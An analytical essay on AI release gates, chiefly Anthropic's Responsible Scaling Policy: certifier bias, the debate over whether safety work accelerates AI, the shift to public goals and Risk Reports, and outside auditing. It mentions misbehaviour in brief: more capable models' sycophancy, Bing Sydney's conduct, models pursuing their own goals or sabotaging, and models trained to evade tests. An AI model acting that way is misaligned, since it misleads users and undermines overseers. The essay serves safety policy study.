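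Greenblatt took a middle view in the same debate. He didn't think Anthropic's employees saw the policy as public relations, guessed that Amodei didn't either, and didn't expect clear, deliberate breaches of procedure. But he mostly agreed that the policy was toothless, because any fairly subjective requirement would depend on what the company's leaders found reasonable. If Anthropic couldn't meet even that standard, he expected the leaders to do what they thought best, perhaps by using the flexibility in the policy, amending it in a way they could defend, or openly loosening it on the grounds that other developers took fewer precautions.

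If Greenblatt is right, a release gate is about as reliable as the judgement of the people who apply it. He still saw some value in having one. Publishing a security standard in advance creates expectations, even if the company misses it, and leaders can cite their policy when investors want them to spend less on safety.

Other participants disagreed about how far good intentions would help. One thought the financial incentives of a trillion-dollar industry outweighed the integrity of Anthropic's staff. Another expected people to cut more corners without realizing it, because each change would look like a necessary update.

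### Reasons to expect an honest certificate

A company's reputation may be worth enough to change the $1.5 billion calculation. At $10 million a day, the hypothetical model earns $3.65 billion a year. If investors value the company at $75 billion, a scandal that cut that value by 2% would cost them $1.5 billion. GovAI adds that Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, which would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators. The reputational argument is good for faults that people are likely to discover, but much weaker for faults that stay hidden, because the certificate is often the only public evidence that the safeguards are adequate.

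Published reports help because staff have to defend their decisions in writing. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it had met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that writing it gave the company a better idea of its biggest weaknesses. He recalls that when staff later discussed exempting customers from classifier guards or changing how the guards worked, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The report therefore affected routine decisions long after the launch. This is more persuasive evidence than a promise about how people would behave in a crisis, although it is the recollection of someone who helped to write the report. Anthropic also decides what to publish and what to redact.

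Employees might object to a lenient certificate, much as Joseph expected his team to refuse to break the policy. Greenblatt doubted that ordinary employees could influence high-stakes decisions by pressuring the company's leaders, but thought new evidence might change their minds.

Staff can only object to shortfalls they can see. Greenblatt noted that one of the easiest ways for security-minded employees to judge a company's defences is to consider how easily they themselves could steal the model weights. They can therefore check, without anyone's permission, whether the company meets a standard that covers theft by such employees. They have no similar way to check whether red-teamers stopped testing too soon. Since the 2026 rewrite, according to GovAI, Anthropic has shared unredacted Risk Reports with staff who have regular clearance, which should let more people spot a weak argument.

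Whistleblower channels, such as Anthropic's anonymous one, mainly help when someone has skipped a test or hidden a result. A generous reading of an ambiguous result usually breaks no rule, so an employee has much less to report. The yearly outside review of procedures has the same limitation.

Supporters can also reply that a gate with a lenient certifier is better than no gate, because without one the invented company might launch on day 20 with no safeguards, rather than first building something that can pass a test. This is probably right if the gate changes nothing else. But a certificate may also reassure customers and governments who would otherwise have looked more closely, in which case a weak one could do net harm. Whether a lenient gate is better than none therefore depends partly on how much outside scrutiny there would have been without the certificate.

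### Telling pressure from good judgement

Several kinds of evidence could show whether pressure to launch is affecting certificates.

| What to look at | Would support the critics | Would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | Shrinks when a launch is running late | Stays the same or grows |
| Borderline results | Mostly end in permission to launch | Often lead to stricter safeguards or more tests |
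| Changes to the standard | Weaken it shortly before it would block a launch | Come at other times and go in both directions |
| Attacks by outsiders after a pass | Soon find serious holes that company testers missed | Find few, despite a real effort |
| Finished products | Never wait for a certificate | Sometimes wait, at a visible cost |

Reports of hurried tests at OpenAI are relevant to the first row, and Anthropic's May 2025 change to ASL-3 is relevant to the third. Late changes are especially hard to interpret because outsiders can hardly tell whether they reflect better understanding or biased judgement. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Greenblatt, pointed out that a company may understand a risk better as the key moment approaches, and could then rationally decide that a lower standard is enough.

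Greenblatt answered that much of the point of a safety policy is to let people comment on it in advance. If a company changes the policy at the last minute, those people may not have time to understand the change and respond. He thought reasonable companies might sometimes do this, but outsiders should treat it as somewhat bad by default, especially without a satisfactory explanation. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic and suggested that companies could set a period for public comment before a change takes effect.

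If late changes to a standard came only from better information, some of them should make it stricter. If both directions were equally likely, three weakenings in a row would happen by chance one time in eight, which proves little, but ten in a row would happen about once in a thousand. However, a company that began with a deliberately cautious policy would tend to loosen it over time even with no launch planned. A fairer test would compare the changes a company makes just before a launch with those it makes at other times.

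## The objection that enabling releases speeds up dangerous AI

Some people object to building safeguards for a company that releases models only when their safeguards are adequate, even if every test is thorough and every reviewer is honest. If the company follows this rule, the model will have adequate safeguards at launch whether the safety team finishes early or late, so finishing early only makes the launch happen sooner. Someone who took the job because powerful AI worries them might therefore spend their time speeding up its arrival.

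### The same safeguard under three rules

In the hypothetical schedule, the product is ready on day 20 and the safeguards on day 35. Suppose the safety team works faster and also finishes on day 20. The effect depends on what the company would otherwise have done. With a binding gate, it would have waited until day 35. With no gate, it would have launched on day 20 and added the safeguards 15 days later. With a gate that it would abandon after a five-day delay, it would have launched on day 25.

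| Rule | If safeguards finish on day 35 | If they finish on day 20 | Effect of finishing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding gate | Launch on day 35 with safeguards | Launch on day 20 with safeguards | Launch 15 days sooner |
| No gate | Launch on day 20, 15 days without safeguards | Launch on day 20 with safeguards | 15 fewer unprotected days |
| Gate abandoned after five days | Launch on day 25, 10 days without safeguards | Launch on day 20 with safeguards | Launch 5 days sooner, 10 fewer unprotected days |

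Suppose the model does $1 million of net harm each day it is on the market with safeguards, and $4 million each day without them. Finishing early costs the world $15 million under the binding gate. It saves $45 million if there is no gate, and $25 million if the company would have abandoned its gate after five days.

Researchers usually can't be sure which kind of company they work for. If they think the gate will either bind or make no difference, then on these figures their work does more good than harm unless they are over 75% confident that it will bind. This is in tension with Joseph's argument, which depends on staff believing that the gate will bind. The more confident they are of that, the more reason they have to think their work mainly brings the launch forward.

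The objection also depends on the $1 million being a net harm. If a model with adequate safeguards does more good than harm, launching it sooner is a benefit, and the safety team's work is worthwhile under all three rules. But if nobody else could have built the safeguards, 15 days understates the effect, because under a binding gate the team determines whether the model comes out at all.

### Why a model that passes might still do harm

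Because a company doesn't bear all the harm from a disaster, its safety standard may allow more risk than society should accept. *When is AI safety research harmful*, a forum post, points out that safety research can then lead to a harmful release. Suppose a company will release a model if the chance of disaster is below 5%, while society would accept only 1%. If safety research cuts the chance from 6% to 4%, the company releases a model it would otherwise have held back, and society faces a 4% risk. If the company was going to release the model anyway, the same research cuts the risk by a third.

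Nielsen (2025) argues more broadly in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger from superhuman AI is the power it gives people to discover and build destructive technologies, even if the AI does what its users want. In his view, making AI systems well-behaved reduces some risks but also makes them easier to sell, which speeds up their development. Militaries and criminals can then adapt the same techniques to build less restrained versions. He believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

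Nielsen assumes AI that outperforms people at almost any intellectual task, so the argument doesn't show that launching a weaker model earlier does net harm. But early launches could become more harmful as models improve. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which presents its author's intuitions, argues that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, but that alignment hasn't improved enough to keep up with the rising stakes. If so, launching today's model early might be good for the world while launching its successor early would be bad, even if the successor scores better on safety tests.

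### The argument over human feedback

People have argued for years about whether safety research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) sped up commercial AI. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers they would rate highly. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch.

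Christiano defended his work that year in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought researchers would struggle to make progress on harder alignment problems before anyone had implemented the basic solutions. He also thought RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue then, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. Others would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway, in his view, and avoiding it would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, which might have made later progress more abrupt. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

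One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of its success to RLHF. Others gave more credit to the free, convenient chat interface. Commenters compared two OpenAI models, one trained on answers that people had rated highly and a later one trained with full RLHF. Some thought the improvement was modest, and it could have come partly from different training data.

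Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to offer a better test. One commenter thought its bad behaviour made it commercially unviable. An outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and the commenter concluded on that basis that RLHF had mattered a lot. This is suggestive, but it is only one product, and the conclusion depends on the guess being right.

A participant who was more sceptical of the $10 billion figure accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total AI investment by 2–5%. They thought this could bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, and estimated the overall effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The hypothetical company's $150 million is about a 67th of $10 billion, so if the effect is proportional to the money, launching 15 days earlier would bring advanced AI forward by a few hours. This calculation leaves out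 how rivals react, and the original estimate was a guess, but it suggests that a single early launch matters much less than making a whole kind of product commercially viable.

RLHF also differs from many of the safeguards that a gate requires. It made chatbots more useful to ordinary customers, so it could increase sales even without a gate. A classifier guard brings in revenue mainly because the gate requires it before launch. The RLHF debate therefore shows how safety research can be commercially valuable, but it is less useful for judging whether classifier guards speed up AI.

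### Can researchers avoid adding to capability?

One response to the RLHF debate is to choose safety work that doesn't make models more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks could distinguish safety improvements from capability improvements. They combined chat models' results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths into a capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then measured the correlation between the models' rankings on each safety benchmark and their capability rankings, with 100% meaning the order was identical.

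The correlation with capability was 82% for a test of whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, and 81% for a test of whether they avoid common misconceptions. Ordinary capability tests correlated with each other by only about 68% on average. A company could therefore improve its results on these safety benchmarks just by training a bigger model. Some benchmarks measured something different. The correlation for sycophancy was −67%, because more capable models were more likely to repeat users' preferred answers.

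These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date. The correlations also don't show that any particular safety technique makes models more capable. But *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would use this kind of measurement to choose safety projects, paying only for work whose correlation with capability was below a set limit. In its model, projects can safely have a higher correlation if deployment is far off, and need a lower one if a lot of safety work remains.

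A classifier guard that added nothing to capability would easily meet such a limit, but it would still bring the hypothetical company's launch forward by 15 days if the gate was what held up the launch. Separating safety from capability addresses the worry that safety research makes AI better at other things, but not the objection that safety research removes the last obstacle to a release.

### Pausing instead

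Some critics would rather pause AI development than let it continue under conditions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives two reasons why slowing down would help safety research. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much safety research also depends on someone being able to slow or stop development. For example, an evaluation that finds a serious danger is of little use if the company goes ahead regardless.

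A pause with a fixed end date would avoid the problem in the three-way comparison. Suppose a regulator bars the hypothetical company from launching before day 60. If the company finishes the safeguards on day 20 instead of day 35, the launch date stays the same, but outside experts have 40 days to attack the safeguards instead of 25.

A pause that lasts until safeguards are good enough is different, because it works like a binding release condition for the whole industry. Finishing the safeguards ends the pause, so people who favour this kind of pause can't consistently reject safety work just because it lets development resume. Their case against companies' own release conditions has to be that the conditions are too lenient or that companies won't keep to them.

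### If rivals would release anyway

People often defend working at a cautious company by arguing that its rivals would release a similar model anyway. If a rival launches one with similar safeguards on day 25, the hypothetical company's earlier launch makes such a model available only five days sooner. Greenblatt thought rival models were about as likely as Claude Opus 4 to need ASL-3, which gives this defence some support, at least for 2025.

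An earlier launch might even reduce accidents and casual misuse by attracting customers away from a rival with weaker safeguards. It would do much less to stop someone trying to make a weapon, who can choose whichever model has the weakest protections.

The defence also assumes that the rival's launch date is fixed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more up front and moved them ahead faster, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied the race. Falling behind led participants to make more unsafe choices. If companies behave similarly, a launch on day 20 might push the rival to cut its testing short. However, a simplified game is weak evidence about how a company's leaders would act.

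How rivals respond may also depend on how dangerous the technology is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance towards a rising safety threshold and share the risk of a disaster. They can race indefinitely only when the risk is low. Restraint becomes harder if the firms can hide their capabilities. The argument that rivals would release anyway is therefore more convincing for a moderately risky AI model than for one that every company recognises as a threat to itself.

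### What else an early launch might achieve

Safeguards can help at companies other than the one that built them. Suppose a rival has a similar model but doesn't require safeguards before release. It copies the hypothetical company's safeguards, and gets them 15 days sooner because the safety team finished early. On the earlier figures, this prevents $45 million in harm, three times the harm from the earlier launch. Anthropic has reported that other companies have bioweapons classifiers, which suggests that such copying happens, but doesn't show how quickly it happens or how well the copies work.

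*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that the spread of safety measures could backfire. Cautious companies would adopt them and slow down, while reckless ones would ignore them and take the lead. This is plausible for measures that are expensive to run. But if a company can't release a model until its safeguards are ready, finishing them sooner helps it keep up. Anyone who mainly fears that reckless companies will take the lead therefore has a reason to want those safeguards finished sooner.

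Companies may also learn from deployment. *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* notes that many alignment techniques work only on large models, so researchers need access to models near the frontier. This access doesn't require a public launch, because a company's own researchers can study a model before release, and a limited release can expose it to more people at lower risk. Still, an internal team could not match the number of users and attackers that a general release brings.

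How much an early launch helps safety depends partly on whether dangerous faults start small. If they do, the launch can reveal them while they are still easy to fix. But *When is AI safety research harmful* considers the possibility that risk jumps when a model gains a particular skill, such as recognising that it is in a training environment. In that case, months of uneventful use might only make the next model seem safer than it is.

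An earlier launch also brings in money that could pay for safety research. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Nielsen agrees that the market pays for this work, but thinks it neglects other kinds of safety, such as preventing dangerous technologies from spreading. A company gains much more from stopping its chatbot from offending customers than from research that protects everyone.

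How the company divides the money also matters. Suppose it spends $7.5 million of the $150 million on safety research and $75 million on developing more capable models. Each dollar of safety research then has to offset any harm from ten dollars of capability research. That might be possible if safety research is badly neglected, but *Against racing to AGI* warns that fierce competition encourages companies to move people and AI systems towards capabilities. And if the $7.5 million goes on safeguards for the company's next model, it may bring that launch forward too.

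## The case for public goals instead of blocking conditions

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough, and began publishing safety goals with target dates. It doesn't have to meet these goals before launching a model. Karnofsky led the policy rewrite after pushing for it for about a year. He agrees with critics that a release condition can bias the people who judge whether a model meets it. But he thinks this happens mainly when the company can't meet the condition, so he wanted to change the condition rather than enforce it more strictly.

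### A target within reach

Karnofsky thinks a forcing function works best when its target is "ambitious but achievable". He bases this on how Anthropic's staff responded to different parts of the old policy. The ASL-3 deployment standard required them to make it hard to trick a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons. This was difficult but turned out to be possible, and he credits the policy with getting it done.

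The ASL-3 security standard worked less well, partly because staff disagreed about what it required. Some thought it required that even skilled engineers with authorised access to the model weights be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such people. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met this easier version even without one of its main security projects, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic adopted that version in May 2025.

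The next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, were much harder to meet. Anthropic had never defined them in detail, but staff generally understood that the company would have to protect its weights from state-backed hackers. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or releasing models only in very limited settings.

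He noticed that staff prepared for these levels with less urgency than for ASL-3. They could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that regulation or slow progress in AI would spare them from having to meet the full requirement. Neither option gave a team a specific task to finish by a set date.

The distant requirements also affected how Anthropic assessed its models. If it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would require it to slow down or stop, even if its competitors didn't. Karnofsky thought this could badly damage the company with little benefit to the public, so he felt enormous pressure to find that models hadn't crossed those thresholds and that safeguards were on track. He advised on those decisions himself, so his view that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls isn't independent.

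The hypothetical company faces a similar change in incentives. If it can build adequate safeguards in time, finding that its model is dangerous costs it $25 million. If nobody knows how to build them and the company has to withhold the model for two years, the same finding costs it $7.3 billion in revenue, almost 300 times as much. The testers might have the same evidence in both cases, but in the second their colleagues have far more reason to hope they don't find the model dangerous.

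Karnofsky wants as much risk reduction as possible for a given burden on the business. This is because he expects burdensome requirements that add little safety to provoke a backlash against safety work in general, not because he values profit for its own sake. But companies can't always tell in advance what is achievable. Amodei had expected even ASL-3 to need research breakthroughs, so if Anthropic had set only targets it already knew how to meet, it might never have attempted the project that Karnofsky now cites as a success.

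### The grey zone

Supporters of release gates had hoped that a single capability threshold would both trigger safeguards and help persuade governments and rivals to act. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect one threshold to do both. It would have to come early enough to stop companies from imposing serious risks, but late enough for the evidence to convince outsiders.

Suppose a company will call a model safe only if it thinks the chance that the model could help someone build a biological weapon is below 5%, while governments will act only if they think the chance is above 60%. Models between those two thresholds are in the grey zone. If the company pauses at 5%, it may wait through several generations of rival models before any government agrees with it, but if it waits for 60%, it may already have released several dangerous models.

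More research may not settle how risky a model is. Anthropic found that quick biology tests couldn't show that the risk from its models was high, and that more powerful models are available before laboratory trials finish. If a trial takes nine months and a company releases a new model every four months, two newer models will be out before the trial ends.

Anthropic dealt with this uncertainty in May 2025 by activating ASL-3 anyway, which was feasible. Such uncertainty is a much bigger problem when the required safeguards are out of reach and the company would have to pause instead. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic paused without compelling evidence, it would appear to be raising a false alarm. He also thinks some companies close behind would see a chance to overtake it and would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

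In their GovAI analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund give more weight to what a pause could achieve. They think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have encouraged collective action. No leading company has made a long pause of this kind, so neither prediction has been tested. Karnofsky accepts that stopping alone might be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document. He opposes committing to it in advance because he doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions.

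The grey zone also affected the AI research threshold, which Anthropic had found hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. Two weeks after publishing that finding, Anthropic removed the threshold in the rewrite. GovAI points out that it also dropped its commitment to make an "affirmative case" if a model crossed the threshold, explaining how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing their own goals to an acceptable level. A sceptic could say that Anthropic removed a requirement just as it was about to apply, but Karnofsky had been arguing for the rewrite since February 2025, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it didn't think the model had crossed the threshold.

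### What replaced the commitment to pause

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out Anthropic's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, if a model can help an expert-backed team make a chemical or biological weapon far more destructive than COVID-19, Anthropic will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

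Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. Developers should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal or misuse such a model. This would probably require security close to RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to prevent theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic says it will work towards this standard but can't commit to meeting it alone.

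GovAI describes Anthropic's new policy as a change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong requirements and could relax them if rivals didn't have similar ones. It now begins with weaker requirements and will adopt stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development and release in two situations. Both concern models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it can stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until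 its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

These commitments depend on information that Anthropic often won't have, especially about models that rivals use only internally. Karnofsky himself expects the commitments to do little good or harm. In every other situation, Anthropic is free to pause but hasn't promised to, and it added a sentence to version 3.1 to make that freedom clear.

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports in place of the general commitment. The Roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, most with target dates. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress towards them.

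In the old Safeguards Report, Anthropic had to argue that its protections met a required standard. In a Risk Report, it must describe how much risk there is, however high, and explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. It must also acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rival models are equally dangerous, and discuss any Roadmap goals it missed. Outside review is required only for heavily redacted reports on very capable models, although METR (2026) has already reviewed part of the first report.

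Karnofsky thinks staff will find it easier to be honest in these reports, because admitting to a high risk no longer forces the company to stop. This is plausible, but the change removes only one source of pressure. A worrying report could still put off customers or draw attention from regulators, and the staff who write it still work for the company.

### The dispute over broken promises

Critics object that a company isn't really committed if it can withdraw a commitment that becomes inconvenient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast.

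Mowshowitz also describes an exchange with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee. A critic had complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that it was hard to take the complaint seriously, and pointed to a passage committing Anthropic to pause scaling or delay releases whenever it couldn't keep up with its safety procedures. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

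Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and every version had an escape clause. But GovAI notes that the original clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version added the broader clause about less careful competitors, so someone who read the policy in its first year had good reason to think that Anthropic would pause in all but the most extreme cases. Mowshowitz adds that even the broader clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards only in response to a rival, whereas it is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold first.

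Some people say they made career decisions because of the old policy. Mowshowitz compares this to an earlier belief, which he shared, that Anthropic would avoid advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later did advance it, and he thinks the company knew people were relying on that belief and did nothing to correct it.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression that it had bound itself to pause, and says the company is responsible for that. But he has been surprised by how few details he has seen about who promised what, and who made important plans based on those promises. It is fair to ask for those details, but people often give such assurances in private conversations, as Habryka says they did to him, so there may be few written records even if the assurances were common.

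Karnofsky thinks people should judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. He always saw the first policy as an early version, and would have pushed for a far less ambitious one had he known how hard it would be to change. He worries that companies will keep bad rules if admitting a mistake is too damaging. But outsiders valued the commitment partly because it limited what Anthropic could do even when its leaders thought an exception was justified. If those leaders can drop the commitment whenever they think it best, outsiders again have to trust their judgement.

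Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon a policy he considers unworkable, but wants people to hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz likewise prefers an open change to a quiet breach later or an amendment just before a release. They therefore disagree with Karnofsky less about whether Anthropic should have kept the old policy than about how much anyone should trust its next commitment.

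Some people asked why Anthropic hadn't kept the old policy until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky answered that staff would have had two incompatible plans, one based on what they could achieve and one on what would make the risk very low. He also expected that using the clause would show other companies that they could scrap inconvenient commitments, without causing any useful alarm.

Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but it would then have fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and relied on the escape clause, but this would have encouraged it to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures, which is the option they prefer. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite but became more positive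 as they studied it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

They still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They would have liked the company to promise a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, or to require the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither promise would have depended on what rivals did. They also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything comparable to Risk Reports.

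Karnofsky is less worried about this because he doesn't believe such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. He accepts that a company with little interest in safety could copy version 3 and publish very thin reports and goals, but he relies on outsiders to notice the difference.

### Do the goals work without the threat of delay?

Karnofsky doubts that the threat of delay was the main reason the old policy worked. In his experience, it worked because everyone at Anthropic knew that the leadership had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. Embarrassment, annoyed managers and bad performance reviews can still motivate people to meet a Roadmap goal. He concedes that these are weaker motivators than the threat of having to stop training models, but hopes that more realistic goals will make up for it.

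The first results are mixed. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records what happened to the goals that it has finished, changed or dropped.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start long-shot security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Plan a test version of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
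| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Counted as complete on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Beat outside bug hunters at finding ways past the bioweapons classifiers | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

The last of these is the best evidence for Karnofsky's approach. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. It built an automated red-teaming system and tested it on eight questions against each of three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human attack in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bug hunters had weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself and, as of October, had not published a detailed account.

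Anthropic also had a commercial reason to pursue this goal. If testing is the last task before a launch, a system that does weeks of work in two days can bring in revenue sooner. The result therefore shows that a public goal can accompany impressive safety work, but it is weaker evidence that such a goal can motivate work with no commercial benefit.

The Constitution goal is a harder test of the case for public goals. Anthropic had planned to thoroughly red-team its arguments that its models were well aligned, including by checking whether its tests could catch models deliberately trained to misbehave. It did less of this than it had intended, published the findings, and gave no reason for the shortfall. It also stopped routinely running a new check of its training data, which was reasonable because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. But when Anthropic (2026) updated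 the Roadmap on 19 October, the Roadmap had no dated goal for alignment, and Anthropic said it was still considering which goals would work best.

Anthropic made better use of its flexibility when it postponed the secure research environment and moved people to a broad programme of smaller security improvements, the kind of work Karnofsky feared the old policy had crowded out. A binding deadline would have made this move harder. However, the finished project largely left out the physical security controls Anthropic had originally included.

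A company that sets and grades its own goals can also keep a good record by choosing easy ones. Anthropic could meet the data goal by writing an internal report. One of its new goals is to publish proposals by 15 January 2027 for how governments could influence the pace of AI development, but it can meet this goal by explaining why it decided not to publish them. The harder goals come later, including a company-wide security upgrade due in July 2027.

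### Are the Risk Reports candid?

Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August 2026, gives some support to Karnofsky's hope that staff would be more honest without the threat of a pause. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a post on the blog rud.is. Anthropic also disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapons filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic therefore revised the more favourable safety verdict from February.

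Mowshowitz had doubted that Risk Reports would be useful. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he says he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. He adds that this assumes Anthropic isn't hiding the most alarming information.

The missing filters are a failure of the safeguards that Anthropic had promised to maintain, and it published its first Risk Report without noticing the problem. But at least five of the eleven months came before the rewrite, so the stricter policy hadn't revealed the problem either. The disclosure doesn't show what Anthropic would have published if the same discovery had required it to pause. Anthropic also still rated every category of risk as "low" or better, so nobody has yet seen how it would report a high one.

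Anthropic has kept amending the rules for these reports, but the basic design remained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version Anthropic listed in mid-November. Public reports must now mark where Anthropic has removed material, which makes it easier for outsiders to see what they are missing. But Anthropic now has to show the unredacted version to only 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, so fewer colleagues may be able to object when a rating looks too generous.

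## The case for moving the verdict outside the company

Anthropic's staff write its Risk Reports, and its executives approve them. In their 2024 interview, Wiblin told Joseph that a group outside the company would ultimately have to apply this kind of policy. He compared it to accounting, where the law requires large corporations to bring in external auditors instead of writing their own rules and confirming that they have followed them. Wiblin thought the same should happen in AI, at least once a test result might block a release or require a company to delete a model. He would feel more comfortable if people with different incentives made that finding.

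Joseph said he would be more comfortable with that too, but he didn't think it was practical yet. Accountants belong to an established profession with clear rules, while AI had no auditors whom everyone trusted to certify, for example, that a model couldn't copy itself across the internet. Greenblatt took a similar view to Wiblin's a year later, after Anthropic's late change to ASL-3. He thought outside auditing and public risk assessment were part of the bare minimum needed before anyone relied on these policies for public safety.

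Launching earns the hypothetical company $10 million a day but earns an outside certifier nothing, so the certifier can ask for 15 more days of testing without losing anything. This advantage holds only if the company can't punish the certifier for being strict.

Financial audit is also a limited model for outside safety verdicts. Auditors compare a company's accounts with rules that other people wrote, whereas someone auditing a safety policy may be comparing the company's conduct with rules it wrote itself. An auditor who refuses to approve the accounts also doesn't stop the company from selling its products. Moving the verdict outside the company could therefore mean several arrangements, which give the outsider different amounts of power.

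| Arrangement | Who pays | Access | Can it delay a launch? | Does it face the launch deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers who advise | The company, the testers' donors or a government | A model and selected documents | Only if the company listens | Yes, if they test just before release |
| Auditors who check that a company followed its own policy | Usually the company | Records of procedures and decisions | Not usually | Not if the audit is yearly |
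| Evaluators embedded in the company | The company or the evaluators' own funders | Internal models, systems and staff | Only by persuasion, under the terms announced so far | Less, because they also work between launches |
| A regulator that can block a release | Usually taxpayers | Whatever the law lets it demand | Yes | Only if the law sets it a time limit |

### Outside testers and reviewers

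Until recently, outside experts often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before launch. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models and how it responds to worrying behaviour, which testing the model alone won't reveal. Late testing puts outside testers under deadline pressure as well, since those who get only a short period of access, as some did in 2025, have to work to the company's schedule even though they gain nothing from the launch.

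Other outsiders review a company's written argument instead of testing the model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if two conditions hold. First, the report covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI is on course to double the pace of AI progress. Second, the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge Anthropic's conclusions for themselves. GovAI calls the first condition "a very high bar". In version 3.2, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review even if neither condition holds.

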